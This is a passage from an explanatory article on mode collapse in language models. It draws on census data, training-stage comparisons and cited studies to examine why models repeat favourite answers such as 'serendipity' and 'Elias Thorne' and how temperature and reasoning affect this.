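The other reason applies when several answers earn the same reward, as often happens in mathematics, where every correct solution scores 1. Equal rewards multiply the answers' starting probabilities by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't change. Training removes the wrong answers, but if the model starts out giving one correct solution nine times as often as another, the target keeps that nine-to-one ratio, whatever the value of β.

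According to the formula, the rarer solution would need a reward β ln 9 higher to be as likely as the other, which is about 0.11 when β is 0.05. GX-Chen and colleagues used this idea in a training method that raises the rewards of good answers the starting model rarely gives. In their experiments, it increased variety without lowering quality, so collapse results from the chosen rewards and could be avoided.

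If raters had no preference among answers to "Pick a word", every word would get the same reward, and the formula's optimum would leave the starting proportions unchanged. Preference tuning can therefore create a favourite, or strengthen an existing one, only if some words get more reward than others.

### Raters who prefer familiar text

Raters may reward some words more than others without meaning to. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people tend to prefer text that is familiar and easy to process, even when it is no better. They call this tendency typicality bias. (The title refers to a way of prompting models for more varied answers.)

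To put the idea into the formula, Zhang and colleagues need a measure of how typical a text is, and they use its log probability under a base model. The reward then has two main parts:

R(y) = R_true(y) + α ln π₀(y)

R_true(y) is the real quality of the reply, and α is the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the optimum gives

π(y) ∝ π₀(y)^γ exp(R_true(y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

Any bias towards familiar text makes γ larger than 1. When several replies are equally good, the quality factor is the same for all of them, so only the power γ changes their proportions.

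Take three equally good answers with starting probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and a bias twice as large as β, so that γ is 3. The cubes are 0.216, 0.027 and 0.001, which add up to 0.244. Dividing each cube by that total gives the new probabilities:

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference tuning | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 |
| Target when γ = 3 | 0.885 | 0.111 | 0.004 |

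With a γ of 3, the leading answer goes from twice as likely as the next one to eight times as likely, although no rater thought it was better. For a choice among single tokens, this has the same effect as lowering the temperature to a third of its value, except that training builds the change into the model.

Zhang and colleagues tested for the bias in HelpSteer, a collection of replies that people had rated separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They compared 6,874 pairs of replies to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, and found that the more typical reply tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated α at 0.57 when they measured typicality with the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, and at 0.65 with the base version of GLM 4.5. Both estimates had a margin of error of 0.07, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

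The link to familiarity is less certain. Two equally correct replies can still differ in clarity or completeness, and a clear reply may also be more predictable, in which case the raters would be rewarding clarity rather than familiarity. The estimates also don't establish how large γ is in any actual model, because they depend on HelpSteer's rating scale and on a per-token average, while β is specific to a training run. HelpSteer rates replies to ordinary requests, so the finding doesn't directly show how people would rate "oak" against "willow".

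### One-word answers at each stage

Most companies release only the finished model, but the makers of OLMo and Tülu also publish copies from each stage of post-training. Parikh ran the 96 census prompts on three such series, collecting 20 answers per prompt at every stage. All three series use DPO for preference tuning, followed by reinforcement learning (RL) with checkable rewards.

The table gives each stage's surprisal, scored against the 105 models in the census, and the entropy of its own answers, both in bits.

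| Model | Measure | Base | After SFT | After DPO | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | Surprisal | 5.88 | 2.44 | 2.18 | 2.15 |
| | Entropy | 3.19 | 1.35 | 1.15 | 1.09 |
| OLMo 3 7B | Surprisal | 5.82 | 3.74 | 3.36 | 3.26 |
| | Entropy | 3.04 | 1.87 | 1.49 | 1.43 |
| Tülu 3 8B | Surprisal | 8.69 | 5.62 | 5.75 | 5.92 |
| | Entropy | 3.92 | 2.93 | 2.88 | 3.00 |

In every row, the largest drop comes with supervised fine-tuning. In OLMo 3.1 32B, that stage accounts for about nine tenths of the total fall in both measures. The share of the model's answers that match the census favourite rises from 23% to 54% at that stage and reaches 57% by the end of training. DPO contributes more clearly in OLMo 3 7B, where it accounts for about a quarter of the total fall in entropy. Tülu 3 becomes slightly less conventional after DPO and again after RL, and the finished model gives the census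 favourite only 18% of the time.

Parikh ran these copies locally, so their absolute scores are not comparable with those of the models in the census. Another open model, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, scored 3.57 bits when run locally and 1.90 bits through the commercial service used for the census. Comparisons between stages of the same model are safer.

"Serendipity" departs from the average pattern. Parikh sent "Pick a word" 200 times to each stage of OLMo 3.1 32B. The base model never answered "serendipity", but after supervised fine-tuning it was the most common answer, at 14%. Its share then fell to 7% after DPO and 2% after RL. Typicality bias would suggest that preference tuning strengthens the leading answer among equally good words, so the share should have grown. The two smaller models never gave the word in 50 tries at any stage. Why "serendipity" nevertheless leads in models from so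 many companies is a separate question from how one answer becomes dominant in a model.

### Why the first step looks larger than it is

Part of the drop between the base model and supervised fine-tuning comes from how the base models were prompted, not from preferences among trees or cheeses. Parikh gave the base models the prompts as raw text to continue. Given "Name a tree. Reply with one word only.", a base model may well continue with another instruction, as in the moon-landing example. The scoring program would then record an unrelated word with a very high surprisal.

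Suppose a base model answers properly half the time, with an average of 2.4 bits, and produces unrelated words at 10 bits each the other half. Its score would be 6.2 bits. If fine-tuning only taught the model to answer every time, the score would fall to 2.4 bits, even though the relative probabilities of the trees it names would not have changed. Unrelated words also raise the entropy.

Parikh checked for this by taking about six of the most common census answers in each category and reading directly which one each model gave the highest probability. The base models already ranked the census favourite first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% for random guessing. In OLMo 3.1 32B the figure was 68% both before and after supervised fine-tuning, but the favourite's share of the probability among those answers rose from 44% to 58%.

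By this measure, the first step is much smaller than the fall from 5.88 to 2.44 bits implies. But this check also has a limit, because it ignores all the probability that a model puts on words outside the six. A base model might rank "oak" above five other trees and still spread most of its probability over hundreds of other words. The true size of the change in preferences is probably between the two results.

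Samanta and colleagues largely avoided the problem by using openings that end just where the number should come, which makes a base model very likely to supply one, and by counting only valid answers. They still found a sudden change at supervised fine-tuning, so learning to answer cannot be the whole explanation.

### The dispute over the stage

Parikh, Fortier and colleagues, and Samanta and colleagues all place most of the change at supervised fine-tuning, while Liu attributes it to preference tuning. They disagree partly about what to measure.

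Liu compared three versions of one model: the base model Mistral-7B, a version after supervised fine-tuning, and Zephyr, which adds DPO. Each version gave ten answers to each of 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Liu grouped two answers together if at least 40% of the distinct letter pairs found in either answer appeared in both. With the base model, no question had all ten answers in a single group. The share was 1.5% after supervised fine-tuning and 4.0% for Zephyr. Liu concludes from this that DPO caused the collapse.

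Those percentages stand for 0, 3 and 8 questions out of 200, so the case for DPO rests on five additional questions. The average number of groups across all 200 questions fell by almost the same amount at each stage, from 9.28 to 8.63 with supervised fine-tuning and then to 8.01 with DPO, so it doesn't single out either stage. The entropy of individual tokens supports Liu's claim better. It fell from 1.70 to 1.52 bits with supervised fine-tuning and then to 1.12 bits with DPO.

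Unlike "Pick a word", a TruthfulQA question can also have a correct answer. When Liu asked what happens if you eat watermelon seeds, all ten answers correctly explained that the seeds pass harmlessly through the body. Repeating a correct answer does not necessarily mean the model has lost anything. The results also depend on answer length. In a test with Qwen3-14B, 32% of questions produced a single group of answers when Liu cut the answers off at 40 tokens, but only 8% did at 200 tokens, since longer texts have more room to differ in wording.

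Fortier and colleagues measured how similar long replies were in meaning. At each training stage, they drew 50 replies to each of the 100 open-ended requests that Jiang and colleagues had used, and calculated the average cosine similarity. They left out the base models, which need special prompts to produce coherent replies. Without that comparison, their result shows how alike the replies are after supervised fine-tuning, but not how much that stage contributed to the similarity.

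| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.790 | 0.822 | 0.831 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.837 |
| Tülu 3.1 8B | 0.706 | 0.802 | 0.807 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 0.732 | 0.819 | 0.815 |

Fortier and colleagues describe the later increases as modest, which is fair for OLMo but less so for Tülu. Schaeffer and colleagues found that replies to the same request typically score 0.70 to 0.72 even when they express different ideas. Tülu 3.1 8B is at that level after supervised fine-tuning and well above it after DPO, so most of the convergence that the scores can show for this model happens during preference tuning. The ranking of the 100 requests by how uniform their replies were stayed nearly the same from stage to stage, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.99.

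*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) also finds that preference tuning makes longer replies substantially more alike, this time across models. It compares OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 at matching training stages. The average embedding distance between different models' replies was 0.252 after supervised fine-tuning. It fell by almost a third, to 0.172, after DPO and then to 0.164 after RL.

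In the 8B Tülu models, how much training reduced variety depends heavily on the measure. DPO made their long replies much more alike in meaning but barely changed the entropy of their one-word answers. On Liu's test, the average number of groups fell from 9.46 to 9.02 with supervised fine-tuning, then rose to 9.31 after DPO and RL, so the finished model was almost as varied as its base. These results are compatible, because a model can learn to write metaphors about time that all have similar meanings and still name many different trees.

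Samanta and colleagues' results suggest that both stages contribute. In their number tasks, supervised fine-tuning determined which distribution the model settled on, and DPO and RL then moved more probability onto its existing peaks. They measured this by adding up the probability that each later stage gave to the options making up the top 90% of the seed distribution. By the end of training, this total was about 1.43 times the base model's average for OLMo 2 and 1.28 times for Tülu 3. Picking a number from 1 to 500 was an exception, as probability did not concentrate on the seed's main options.

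For short answers, the evidence suggests that supervised fine-tuning determines which answer becomes the favourite and causes most of the narrowing, although comparisons with a base model's raw completions exaggerate its share. For longer replies, preference tuning narrows the range considerably further in some models. The relative size of the two effects on longer replies is unknown, because studies of open-ended replies have no comparable figures for base models.

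### Two models from one base

The amount of collapse also depends on the details of the training. DeepSeek's v3-0324 and v3.2 derive from the same base model. In the census, v3-0324 has a surprisal of 1.61 bits, close to the average for large companies, while v3.2 has 3.23 bits, the third highest of all 105 models. This means v3.2's answers are about a third as likely among the other models as those of v3-0324.

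The two models differ just as much in how often they repeat an answer. DeepSeek v3-0324 gave the same answer in all eight runs for 35 of the 96 categories, compared with only 7 for v3.2. V3.2 sometimes answered "Esperanto" or "Swahili" when asked for a language, and "Charleston" when asked for a dance. In an earlier version of the census, Parikh ran some of the prompts on both models through the same hosting service and found the same contrast, so a difference between services can't be the cause.

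Most of the gap comes from how widely the models spread their probability. At temperature 0, where a model gives only its top choice, v3.2 scores 2.03 bits and v3-0324 scores 1.48. The gap shrinks from 1.62 bits to 0.55, so v3.2's top choices are much more conventional than its usual answers. Still, the two models' most common answers differ in 40 of the 96 categories.

According to DeepSeek's release notes, v3-0324 is the original base with new post-training, which included learning from replies written by the company's reasoning model R1. The later v3.2 had continued training and a new form of reinforcement learning. Comparing the two therefore does not isolate the effect of post-training, let alone of any single part of it. It does show that a shared base does not determine how far a model collapses. Learning from another model's text cannot be the deciding factor by itself either, since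 v3.2 was also trained on such text and is one of the most varied models in the census.

Liu found similar differences between companies' models. All ten answers fell into one group for 28.5% of questions with Qwen3-14B, 5.5% with Llama 3.2 3B and 1.0% with the instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B. These models differ in size and base model as well as in post-training, so they are weaker evidence about the effect of post-training than the DeepSeek pair. Zephyr and Tülu 3 are more comparable, since they are similar in size and both used DPO with the same penalty strength (β = 0.1). All ten answers fell into one group for 4.0% of questions with Zephyr and 0.5% with Tülu 3, so penalty strength alone does not predict how varied a model's answers will be. The two also had different base models and preference data, and Tülu 3 went through an additional stage of reinforcement learning.

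## Why do separately trained models settle on the same word?

Post-training explains why a model keeps repeating an answer, but not why models from different companies repeat the same one. The models in the census gave 122 different words when asked to pick a word. If training had concentrated each model's answers on one of those words at random, two models would have had the same most common answer less than 1% of the time.

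Something must therefore steer the models towards the same answer. They might learn it from the human text they share, from text that other models wrote, or from similar graders during preference tuning. Some also descend from the same earlier models. Jiang and colleagues mention several of these as possible causes of the similarity they measured, but leave the question open because most companies keep their training methods secret.

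### Is it simply the most common word?

Large models learn from much of the same text. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), which compares models' legal judgments with people's, points to shared web collections such as those derived from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. According to *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026), nobody can train today's largest models on completely separate data. The simplest explanation would be that each model answers with the fitting word it has seen most often.

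Parikh tested this with a list of word frequencies from several collections of text. The test compared all the answers that any model had given in each category. The models' favourite was the most common word in text in only 14 of the 96 categories. "Potato" is about three times as common in text as "carrot", but the models answered "Name a vegetable" with "carrot" 92% of the time and with "potato" only 4 times in 828. "Serendipity" ranks 113th in text frequency among the 122 answers to "Pick a word".

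If models drew their answers in proportion to word frequency, the census favourite would get an average share of 12%, but it actually gets 63%. Mode collapse can't make word frequency explain this result, because sharpening a distribution preserves the order of the answers. Cubing the probabilities, as in the previous section's typicality example, would turn a threefold lead for "potato" into a nearly thirtyfold one.

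The test even favored the frequency explanation, because it left out common words that no model had given and counted every sense of a word. The count for "rose" the flower, for example, included "rose" the past tense of "rise". Within a category, models do tend to give more common words more often, with an average rank correlation of 0.30. Frequency helps determine which words are candidates, but it rarely determines which one models give most often.

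### What base models already prefer

Overall frequency may be the wrong measure, because a language model predicts which word comes next in a particular context. "Potato" could be common in text because of recipes and menus, while writers who need an example of a vegetable more often choose "carrot". This is conjecture, because nobody has counted how often each word appears in such contexts, but the probabilities in base models provide indirect evidence.

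When Parikh checked base models' probabilities, the models already ranked the census favourite first in 56% to 68% of categories. These base models come from more than one developer. Meta trained Llama 3.1, on which Tülu 3 is built, and the Allen Institute for AI, a research organisation, trained the OLMo models from scratch. Much of the agreement between companies therefore exists before post-training begins. The other 32% to 44% of categories need another explanation.

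Models also partly agree and partly disagree in their choice of metaphors. Fortier and colleagues tried their chatbot-style opening, "Sure! Happy to help.", on three base models and five topics. The table shows each model's most common comparison and its share of 100 answers.

| Topic | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 3 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt | shadow, 51% | shadow, 30% | shadow, 37% |
| Language | bridge, 21% | bridge, 56% | bridge, 43% |
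| Time | river, 87% | thief, 85% | thief, 76% |
| Hope | light, 33% | candle, 29% | lighthouse, 34% |
| Nostalgia | time machine, 30% | blanket, 31% | ghost, 16% |

The three base models share a favourite for doubt and language, but have merely related favourites for hope and unrelated ones for nostalgia. For time, two of the three prefer the thief, but finished models overwhelmingly choose the river. A base model evidently holds several strong associations, and post-training can bring out a different one than a particular opening does. Fortier and colleagues also did a preliminary check of pretraining text and found, like Parikh, that frequency alone does not predict the favourite.

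Samanta and colleagues looked for preferences shared by two model series, OLMo 2 and Tülu 3, in their random-number tasks. They collected 100 distributions from one series' base model and picked the one closest to the other series' average behaviour after supervised fine-tuning. They report that a distribution found this way can predict how the other series behaves. However, they picked it from 100 candidates by comparing them with the behaviour it was meant to predict. The Allen Institute also post-trained both series in similar ways, so the result is weak evidence that models from different companies agree.

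A base model could also pick up a preference from chatbot text, which recent pretraining data includes. Of the three base models in the table, Qwen3 needed the least prompting to converge, and Fortier and colleagues suggest that it may have seen more chatbot-style text in pretraining.

Models could also converge because they describe the same world. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* finds that separately trained models develop similar internal representations, whereas untrained models with the same architecture have almost nothing in common. The similarity therefore comes from training, but the study doesn't establish how much of it reflects shared data and how much a shared world. A shared world may be enough to explain why models asked to name a desert choose the Sahara, which stands out in almost any description of deserts, but no fact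 about the world singles out "serendipity" in the same way.

### Typical examples and words worth picking

Models may give the most typical example of a category rather than the most common word. If "typical" means what people think of first, the evidence is mostly against this, because the models and the American students in the census comparison shared a leading answer in only 5 of 14 categories. But the typical examples in writing may differ from those in conversation, and "oak" could be the tree that authors usually choose. Nobody has yet measured how typical each answer is in text independently of the models' answers, and without that measure the explanation risks being circular.

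"Pick a word" doesn't specify a category, so the idea has to be adapted. People mention "serendipity" and "ephemeral" because they like the words' sound or meaning, and many web pages list favourite or beautiful words. This is also conjecture, but a request to pick a word might lead a model to produce words that seem worth picking.

Results from the base version of OLMo 3.1 32B don't support this explanation. The model never answered "serendipity" in 199 usable replies, so the word's true rate is below about 1.5% with 95% confidence. But a base model may not treat the prompt as a request, so the association could have been present without showing up in this test.

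### Tracing "serendipity" through OLMo's training data

The word became OLMo's most common answer only after supervised fine-tuning. Parikh searched OLMo's public training data for the source. The word appears in 395 of 2.15 million fine-tuning examples, or about one in 5,400.

Some of these examples teach the model to use tools through invented conversations in which an assistant calls a program and receives a result. One of the invented programs returns a random word, most often "serendipity" (21 times). A language model wrote the program's results, so these "random" words are the words that model tends to produce, and OLMo learned from them.

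The matching timing is only a correlation, because supervised fine-tuning changed many things at once, including whether the model treated "Pick a word" as a request. The base model might already have favoured the word but not shown it until it learned to answer, just as fine-tuning brought out favourite metaphors that appeared nowhere in Fortier and colleagues' examples. The random-word tool can also account for at most 21 of the 395 examples.

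The smaller OLMo 3 7B never gave the word in 50 tries. If it had matched the larger model's 14% rate after fine-tuning, the chance of this would have been less than one in a thousand. If the smaller model trained on similar examples, those examples are not enough by themselves to produce the favourite. Parikh proposes testing this directly by fine-tuning an open base model twice, once with the examples that contain the word and once without them.

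Even if the test succeeded, it would not show where the preference for "serendipity" began, because the model that wrote the tool's results must have learned it somewhere too. Learning from other models can explain how a favourite word spreads, but not why this word became a favourite.

### How favourites could spread between companies

A developer can train a model on another model's output deliberately, which is called distillation, or accidentally, by collecting it from the web. Jiang and colleagues suggest shared data sources and contamination with model-written text as possible causes of agreement. They also noticed that OpenAI's GPT models and Alibaba's commercial Qwen models resemble models from other families more than most models do. This could be because many developers trained on GPT and Qwen output. However, a model that gives especially conventional answers would also resemble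 other models, even if nobody had trained on its output.

DeepSeek's v3-0324, which was trained partly on R1's replies, is a clearer example of distillation, though within a single company. In the census, R1 scores 1.92 bits and v3-0324 scores 1.61, so v3-0324 is the more conventional of the two. Distillation could have passed on some of the words R1 gives most often, but something else must have brought v3-0324 closer to the other companies' models.

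Habits may also pass less easily between model families than within them. *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From* (2026) trained a small Qwen2.5 model on text from four sources. Its benchmark scores improved most when it learned from its own text, less with text from a close relative, and least with text from another family. Text from Qwen3-8B helped less than text from the weaker but more closely related Qwen2.5-7B. However, a model could still copy a favourite word from text that doesn't improve its scores.

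### Elias, the lighthouse keeper

Researchers have also searched for the origin of Elias Thorne, a name that different chatbots favour in stories. Dellinger (2026), in *Why Do Chatbots Keep Telling Stories About Someone Named 'Elias Thorne'?*, credits the software engineer Daniel May with first noticing that chatbots kept using the name. The original investigation, Hamilton and Mimno's *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026), dates from May. News reports covered the subject again in October, including *Cornell study finds AI stories repeatedly return to lighthouses and Elias* (2026).

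Hamilton and Mimno sent five simple requests, such as "Write a story", 1,000 times each to Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4 Mini and a 7B OLMo model. A lighthouse appeared in 51% of the 20,000 stories, a keeper in 48% and the name Elias in 26.5%. At least one of eleven words, including these three, "Mara", "Elara" and "clockmaker", appeared in 88% of the stories. Claude gave 56% of its stories the same title, "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret". Two thirds of all the stories contained some combination of the words "lighthouse", "Elias" and "keeper", which Dellinger describes as two thirds featuring Elias the lighthouse keeper.

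*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) found that stories by models were consistently more alike than stories by people, especially when the same model wrote them. The human stories came from a Reddit forum for writing prompts, and the models wrote theirs from the same prompts. Annotators read a reference story and judged which of two others was closer to it.

To find where Elias came from, Hamilton and Mimno compared the new stories with 2,700 English-language novels published between 2007 and 2021 and with OLMo 3's training data. They trained a program to pick out the fiction in that data. The table shows how often four of the words appear per million words.

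| Word | Models' new stories | Novels | Fiction in pretraining data | Fiction in post-training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
| keeper | 1,495 | 7.2 | 14.7 | 10.0 |
| lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |

The models use "Elias" about 900 times as often as novelists do. The names are about as rare in amateur fiction from Reddit as in the novels, so human storytelling does not explain the pattern. They are much more common in the post-training stories, though still far rarer than in the models' output. "Elara" hardly occurs in the novels, which suggests that models wrote many of the post-training stories that contain it. If so, OLMo picked up some of the habit from other models' text.

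That text makes up a small part of the data. Of the 78,958 stories in OLMo's post-training data, 3,053, or about 4%, contain any of the eleven words. The share is 3% in the supervised fine-tuning data, 8% in the preference tuning data and 11% in the reinforcement learning data.

Many of the other stories are fan fiction about copyrighted characters or contain adult material, and Hamilton and Mimno speculate that training steers models away from them and towards safe alternatives, such as a quiet tale about a lighthouse. Preference tuning could produce such a shift from a modest difference in reward. Raising a type of story from 4% to 88% of a model's output means multiplying its odds by about 190. According to the formula in the previous section, that takes a reward advantage of about 0.26 when β, the weight of the penalty for change, is 0.05. The size of the shift is therefore plausible,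 but nobody has tested the hypothesis by retraining a model.

The 4% figure may also understate how often lighthouses appear in answers to open requests. It covers all stories, and many of the fan-fiction ones were presumably answers to requests for particular characters. A model asked to "write a story" would draw mainly on answers to similarly open requests, so, as with "carrot" and "potato", the frequency in that context matters more than the overall frequency. Hamilton and Mimno did find the lighthouse stories concentrated among generic fiction.

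How the words spread between companies is even less certain. Antipov (2026), in *У ChatGPT, Claude и Gemini новая одержимость* ("ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini have a new obsession"), reports that the researchers consider WildChat a possible starting point, because other training sets include material from it. But stories derived from WildChat contain the eleven words less often than OLMo's post-training stories as a whole, and the training data of the three commercial models is secret.

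The name has since spread beyond chatbots. Dellinger describes "Elias Thorne" as the hero of fantasy books, the artist on ambient music tracks and the author of a handbook on alternative cancer treatments. Future models could learn the name from such texts. But the texts can't explain how models first came to use it if, as seems likely, the people who published them got the name from models.

### Do graders favour the same answers?

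Preference tuning could also make different models' answers more alike if companies used similar graders. Developers often replace human raters with a reward model, a program trained to predict the raters' scores, or with a language model that grades answers.

Graders' errors make separately trained models agree more often only if those errors tend to favor the same answer. In the previous section's example, a reward 0.1 higher turned an even split between two answers into 88/12. Suppose people like both answers equally, but each company's graders overrate one of them by 0.1. If both groups overrate the same answer, independent draws from the two models match 79% of the time. If they overrate different answers, the draws match 21% of the time. If the groups' errors were unrelated, the average would be 50%, the same as before training.

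Jiang and colleagues tested how well automated graders match human ratings. They collected 15 replies to each of 50 open-ended requests, had 25 people rate each reply, and compared the average ratings with scores from six reward models and four language-model judges. The correlation was lower among replies that people rated about equally, and among replies on which people disagreed. Jiang and colleagues argue that reward models give unequal scores to equally good replies, so training rewards some of them too much.

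The experiment did not measure whether graders prefer the most common outputs, although Parikh cites it as showing that they do. A low correlation with human ratings does not show which replies the graders overrate, or whether different graders overrate the same ones. Part of the drop in correlation is also expected, because when the human ratings in a group barely differ, small random errors are enough to weaken any correlation.

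Human raters might instead push the models toward the same word. If people generally prefer familiar text, as Zhang and colleagues argue, raters at different companies would reward the same familiar answers even if the companies shared no software. This would strengthen favourites that the base models already have in common, although the decline of "serendipity" in OLMo does not fit this explanation.

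### Family resemblance and shared second choices

Models from one company often share a base model, training data or methods, and the census includes 16 GPT models. To check whether this overlap inflates the agreement, Parikh scored each model again using only the answers of unrelated models. The ranking hardly changed (rank correlation 0.993). The effect was greatest in the GPT family, where GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose by only 0.16 bits. Models from different families therefore also agree on the main favourites.

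Common descent might still show up in rarer answers, which two models are less likely to share by chance. Parikh compared all 5,460 pairs of models and at first found 259 that shared more rare answers than random partners would. But two unrelated models will also share more rare answers if both tend to avoid the favourite, and models differ in how unusual their other answers are. After Parikh allowed for both tendencies, no pair stood out. This does not prove that the pairs are unrelated, because with only 96 categories, any two models have few chances to share a rare answer.

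Parikh got a clearer result by combining the pairs by family. Each pair received a score for its shared answers other than the favourite, with rarer answers counting more. Pairs from the same family scored 6.01 points higher on average than unrelated pairs. The gap was only 2.66 in simulations that redrew each answer from words about as unusual. Of the 93 models with relatives in the census, 56 were most similar to a relative, compared with about 43 in the simulations. Related models therefore share particular rare answers as well as a general tendency to give unusual ones.

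Unrelated models often share a second choice too. When the models named an inventor other than Edison, 95% of the answers were "Tesla". "Mustard" made up 91% of the condiments other than ketchup, and "mango" made up 77% of the fruits other than apple. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Fable 5 both answered "mango" every time.

These second choices suggest that models share more than their top answer in each category. Similar pretraining text could give them similar rankings of answers, and preference tuning preserves the order of answers with equal rewards. Training on another model's replies could also pass on that model's second choice, if it appeared in them often enough.

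## Do temperature, reasoning or the wording of the request change the answer?

The census used a temperature of 1.0, each service's standard reasoning setting and one fixed wording. Changing any of these can change how likely a model is to give each answer. But in many cases the model still has a favourite, either the same one or a new one.

### What a higher temperature does

Temperature T raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

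p_T(x) = p(x)^(1/T) / Σ p(y)^(1/T)

The sum in the denominator runs over all tokens y. The formula raises the odds between any two options to the power 1/T. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, a model gives one word a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, or odds of 9 to 1. A temperature of 0.5 squares the odds to 81 to 1, and a temperature of 2 takes their square root, giving 3 to 1.

| Temperature | Favourite | Other word | Odds | Entropy |
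|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98.8% | 1.2% | 81 to 1 | 0.10 bits |
| 1 | 90% | 10% | 9 to 1 | 0.47 bits |
| 2 | 75% | 25% | 3 to 1 | 0.81 bits |

Here the higher temperature gives the second word a real chance, but a collapsed distribution can be far more lopsided. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* reports gaps of more than 14 between the natural logarithms of the two leading options' probabilities. A gap of 14 means odds of e¹⁴, about 1.2 million to 1. At a temperature of 2, the highest GPT-4o's interface accepts, the odds are still e⁷, about 1,100 to 1. A 70/30 split would require a temperature of nearly 17.

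Very high temperatures also raise the probability of tokens that make no sense. Suppose the favourite has 90%, a hundred other suitable words share almost all of the rest, and 100,000 unsuitable tokens share 0.1%. At a temperature of 2, the favourite falls to about 7% and the other suitable words rise to 22%, but the unsuitable tokens take 71%. To prevent this, many services cut off unlikely tokens before the draw, keeping only the k most probable (top-k) or the smallest set whose probabilities add up to p (top-p). This narrows the distribution further by removing rare answers.

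In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) asked Alibaba's Qwen3 models to draw numbers from a stated distribution, such as the digits 0 to 9 with equal probability. They tried temperatures from 0 to 2 and, separately, loosened or removed the cut-offs. Higher temperatures brought the results closer to the target, but the models still favoured digits such as 7 and 5. The bias remained at temperatures up to 10, and the models often failed to give a readable answer.

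Temperature has more effect on longer replies, because each token is another chance for them to diverge. Misaki and Akiba (2025), in *String Seed of Thought*, asked DeepSeek-R1 for eight replies to each of 100 open-ended requests. Each set of eight contained an average of 4.7 distinct answers at a temperature of 0.6 and 5.6 at 1.0. But Yun, An and colleagues, in *The Price of Format*, found that models still gave similar replies at high temperatures. They trace part of the similarity to the chat template, the markers that separate a user's turn from the assistant's. This fits the earlier finding that a chatbot-style opening is enough to make a base model favour one metaphor.

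### Temperature 0, and services that ignore it

Lowering the temperature to 0 should make a model give its top choice every time. Parikh repeated the whole census at this setting and scored the answers against the original ones. The requests went through OpenRouter, which forwards each one to a company hosting the model. Only 58 of the 105 routes applied the setting. On the other 47, which include every Claude model and every GPT model from GPT-5 on, the answers varied as much as before.

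Parikh counted a route as applying the setting if the number of different answers in four runs fell by at least 0.2 on average. A model whose answers hardly vary cannot pass this test. Claude Opus 4.5 gave an average of only 1.2 different answers in eight runs, so the number could hardly fall, and its result does not show whether the service applied the setting. Models with more varied answers give clearer evidence.

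Where the setting worked, the most unusual models moved back towards the common answers. The table shows their surprisal, in bits.

| Model | Temperature 1.0 | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 5.30 | 3.32 |
| Hermes 4 70B | 3.68 | 1.83 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 3.23 | 2.03 |
| WizardLM-2 | 3.04 | 0.94 |

Parikh groups WizardLM-2 and Hermes with the persona-tuned and community-tuned models. At temperature 0, WizardLM-2 became the most conventional model in the census. Its first choices matched those of the other models, and it had seemed original only because it often drew something else. Phi-4 kept the highest score, so at least some of its first choices differ from the other models'.

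For the routes that ignored the temperature setting, Parikh instead scored each model's most frequent answer in every category. Claude Fable 5 scored 1.81 bits and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 1.08, so Fable's unusual answers come from stable preferences such as gouda and mango. This measure is less exact than running the model at temperature 0. WizardLM-2 scored 1.95 bits on it, about twice its score at temperature 0, probably because the most frequent of eight widely scattered answers is often not the model's most likely answer.

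### Reasoning before answering

Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they reply. In 25 of the models in the census, reasoning is on by default but users can switch it off. These models averaged 1.54 bits of surprisal with reasoning on and 2.10 with it off, and 22 of the 25 gave more conventional answers with it on. The 0.56-bit difference means that their typical answer with reasoning on was about one and a half times as likely among the other models as their typical answer with it off.

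The comparison may overstate the effect somewhat, because the answers used for scoring came from models at their default settings, and many of those models were also reasoning. Parikh's averages don't show whether reasoning changes a model's most common answer or only makes it give the same one more often. One possible explanation for the effect is that a model that considers several trees before answering ends up with the one that seems most expected, but nobody has tested this.

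Reasoning had a different effect on requests for random numbers, making the answers less repetitive without removing the bias. With reasoning switched off, Qwen3 answered 42 every time Gu and colleagues asked for a number from 1 to 100. They also measured the probabilities Qwen3-8B assigned when asked for a random digit, and found 66% on one digit and 31% on another. Its base model gave no digit more than 14%.

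Asking a model to think step by step can make its answers less evenly distributed. Zhang and colleagues asked several models to roll a die 600 times and measured how far the results were from those of a fair die. The distance, a KL divergence that would be 0 for a perfectly fair die, was 0.93 with a plain request and 1.16 with step-by-step reasoning. But Misaki and Akiba found that longer reasoning helped one open model produce more evenly spread numbers between 0 and 127.

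These results can be reconciled. A chain of reasoning involves hundreds of random draws, one for each token, but they add variety to the answer only if it depends on them. If every chain ends in "so I'll pick 42", the earlier draws don't change the answer.

### Moving from one peak to another

When a model avoids the most common answer, it usually gives the same alternative as other models. "Mustard" makes up 91% of condiment answers other than "ketchup", "broccoli" makes up 83% of vegetable answers other than "carrot", and "Apple" makes up 89% of brand answers other than "Nike". Some models stray further than others. When Claude Opus 4.5 doesn't give the most common answer, 82% of its answers are the second or third most common in the census, compared with 18% for Phi-4.

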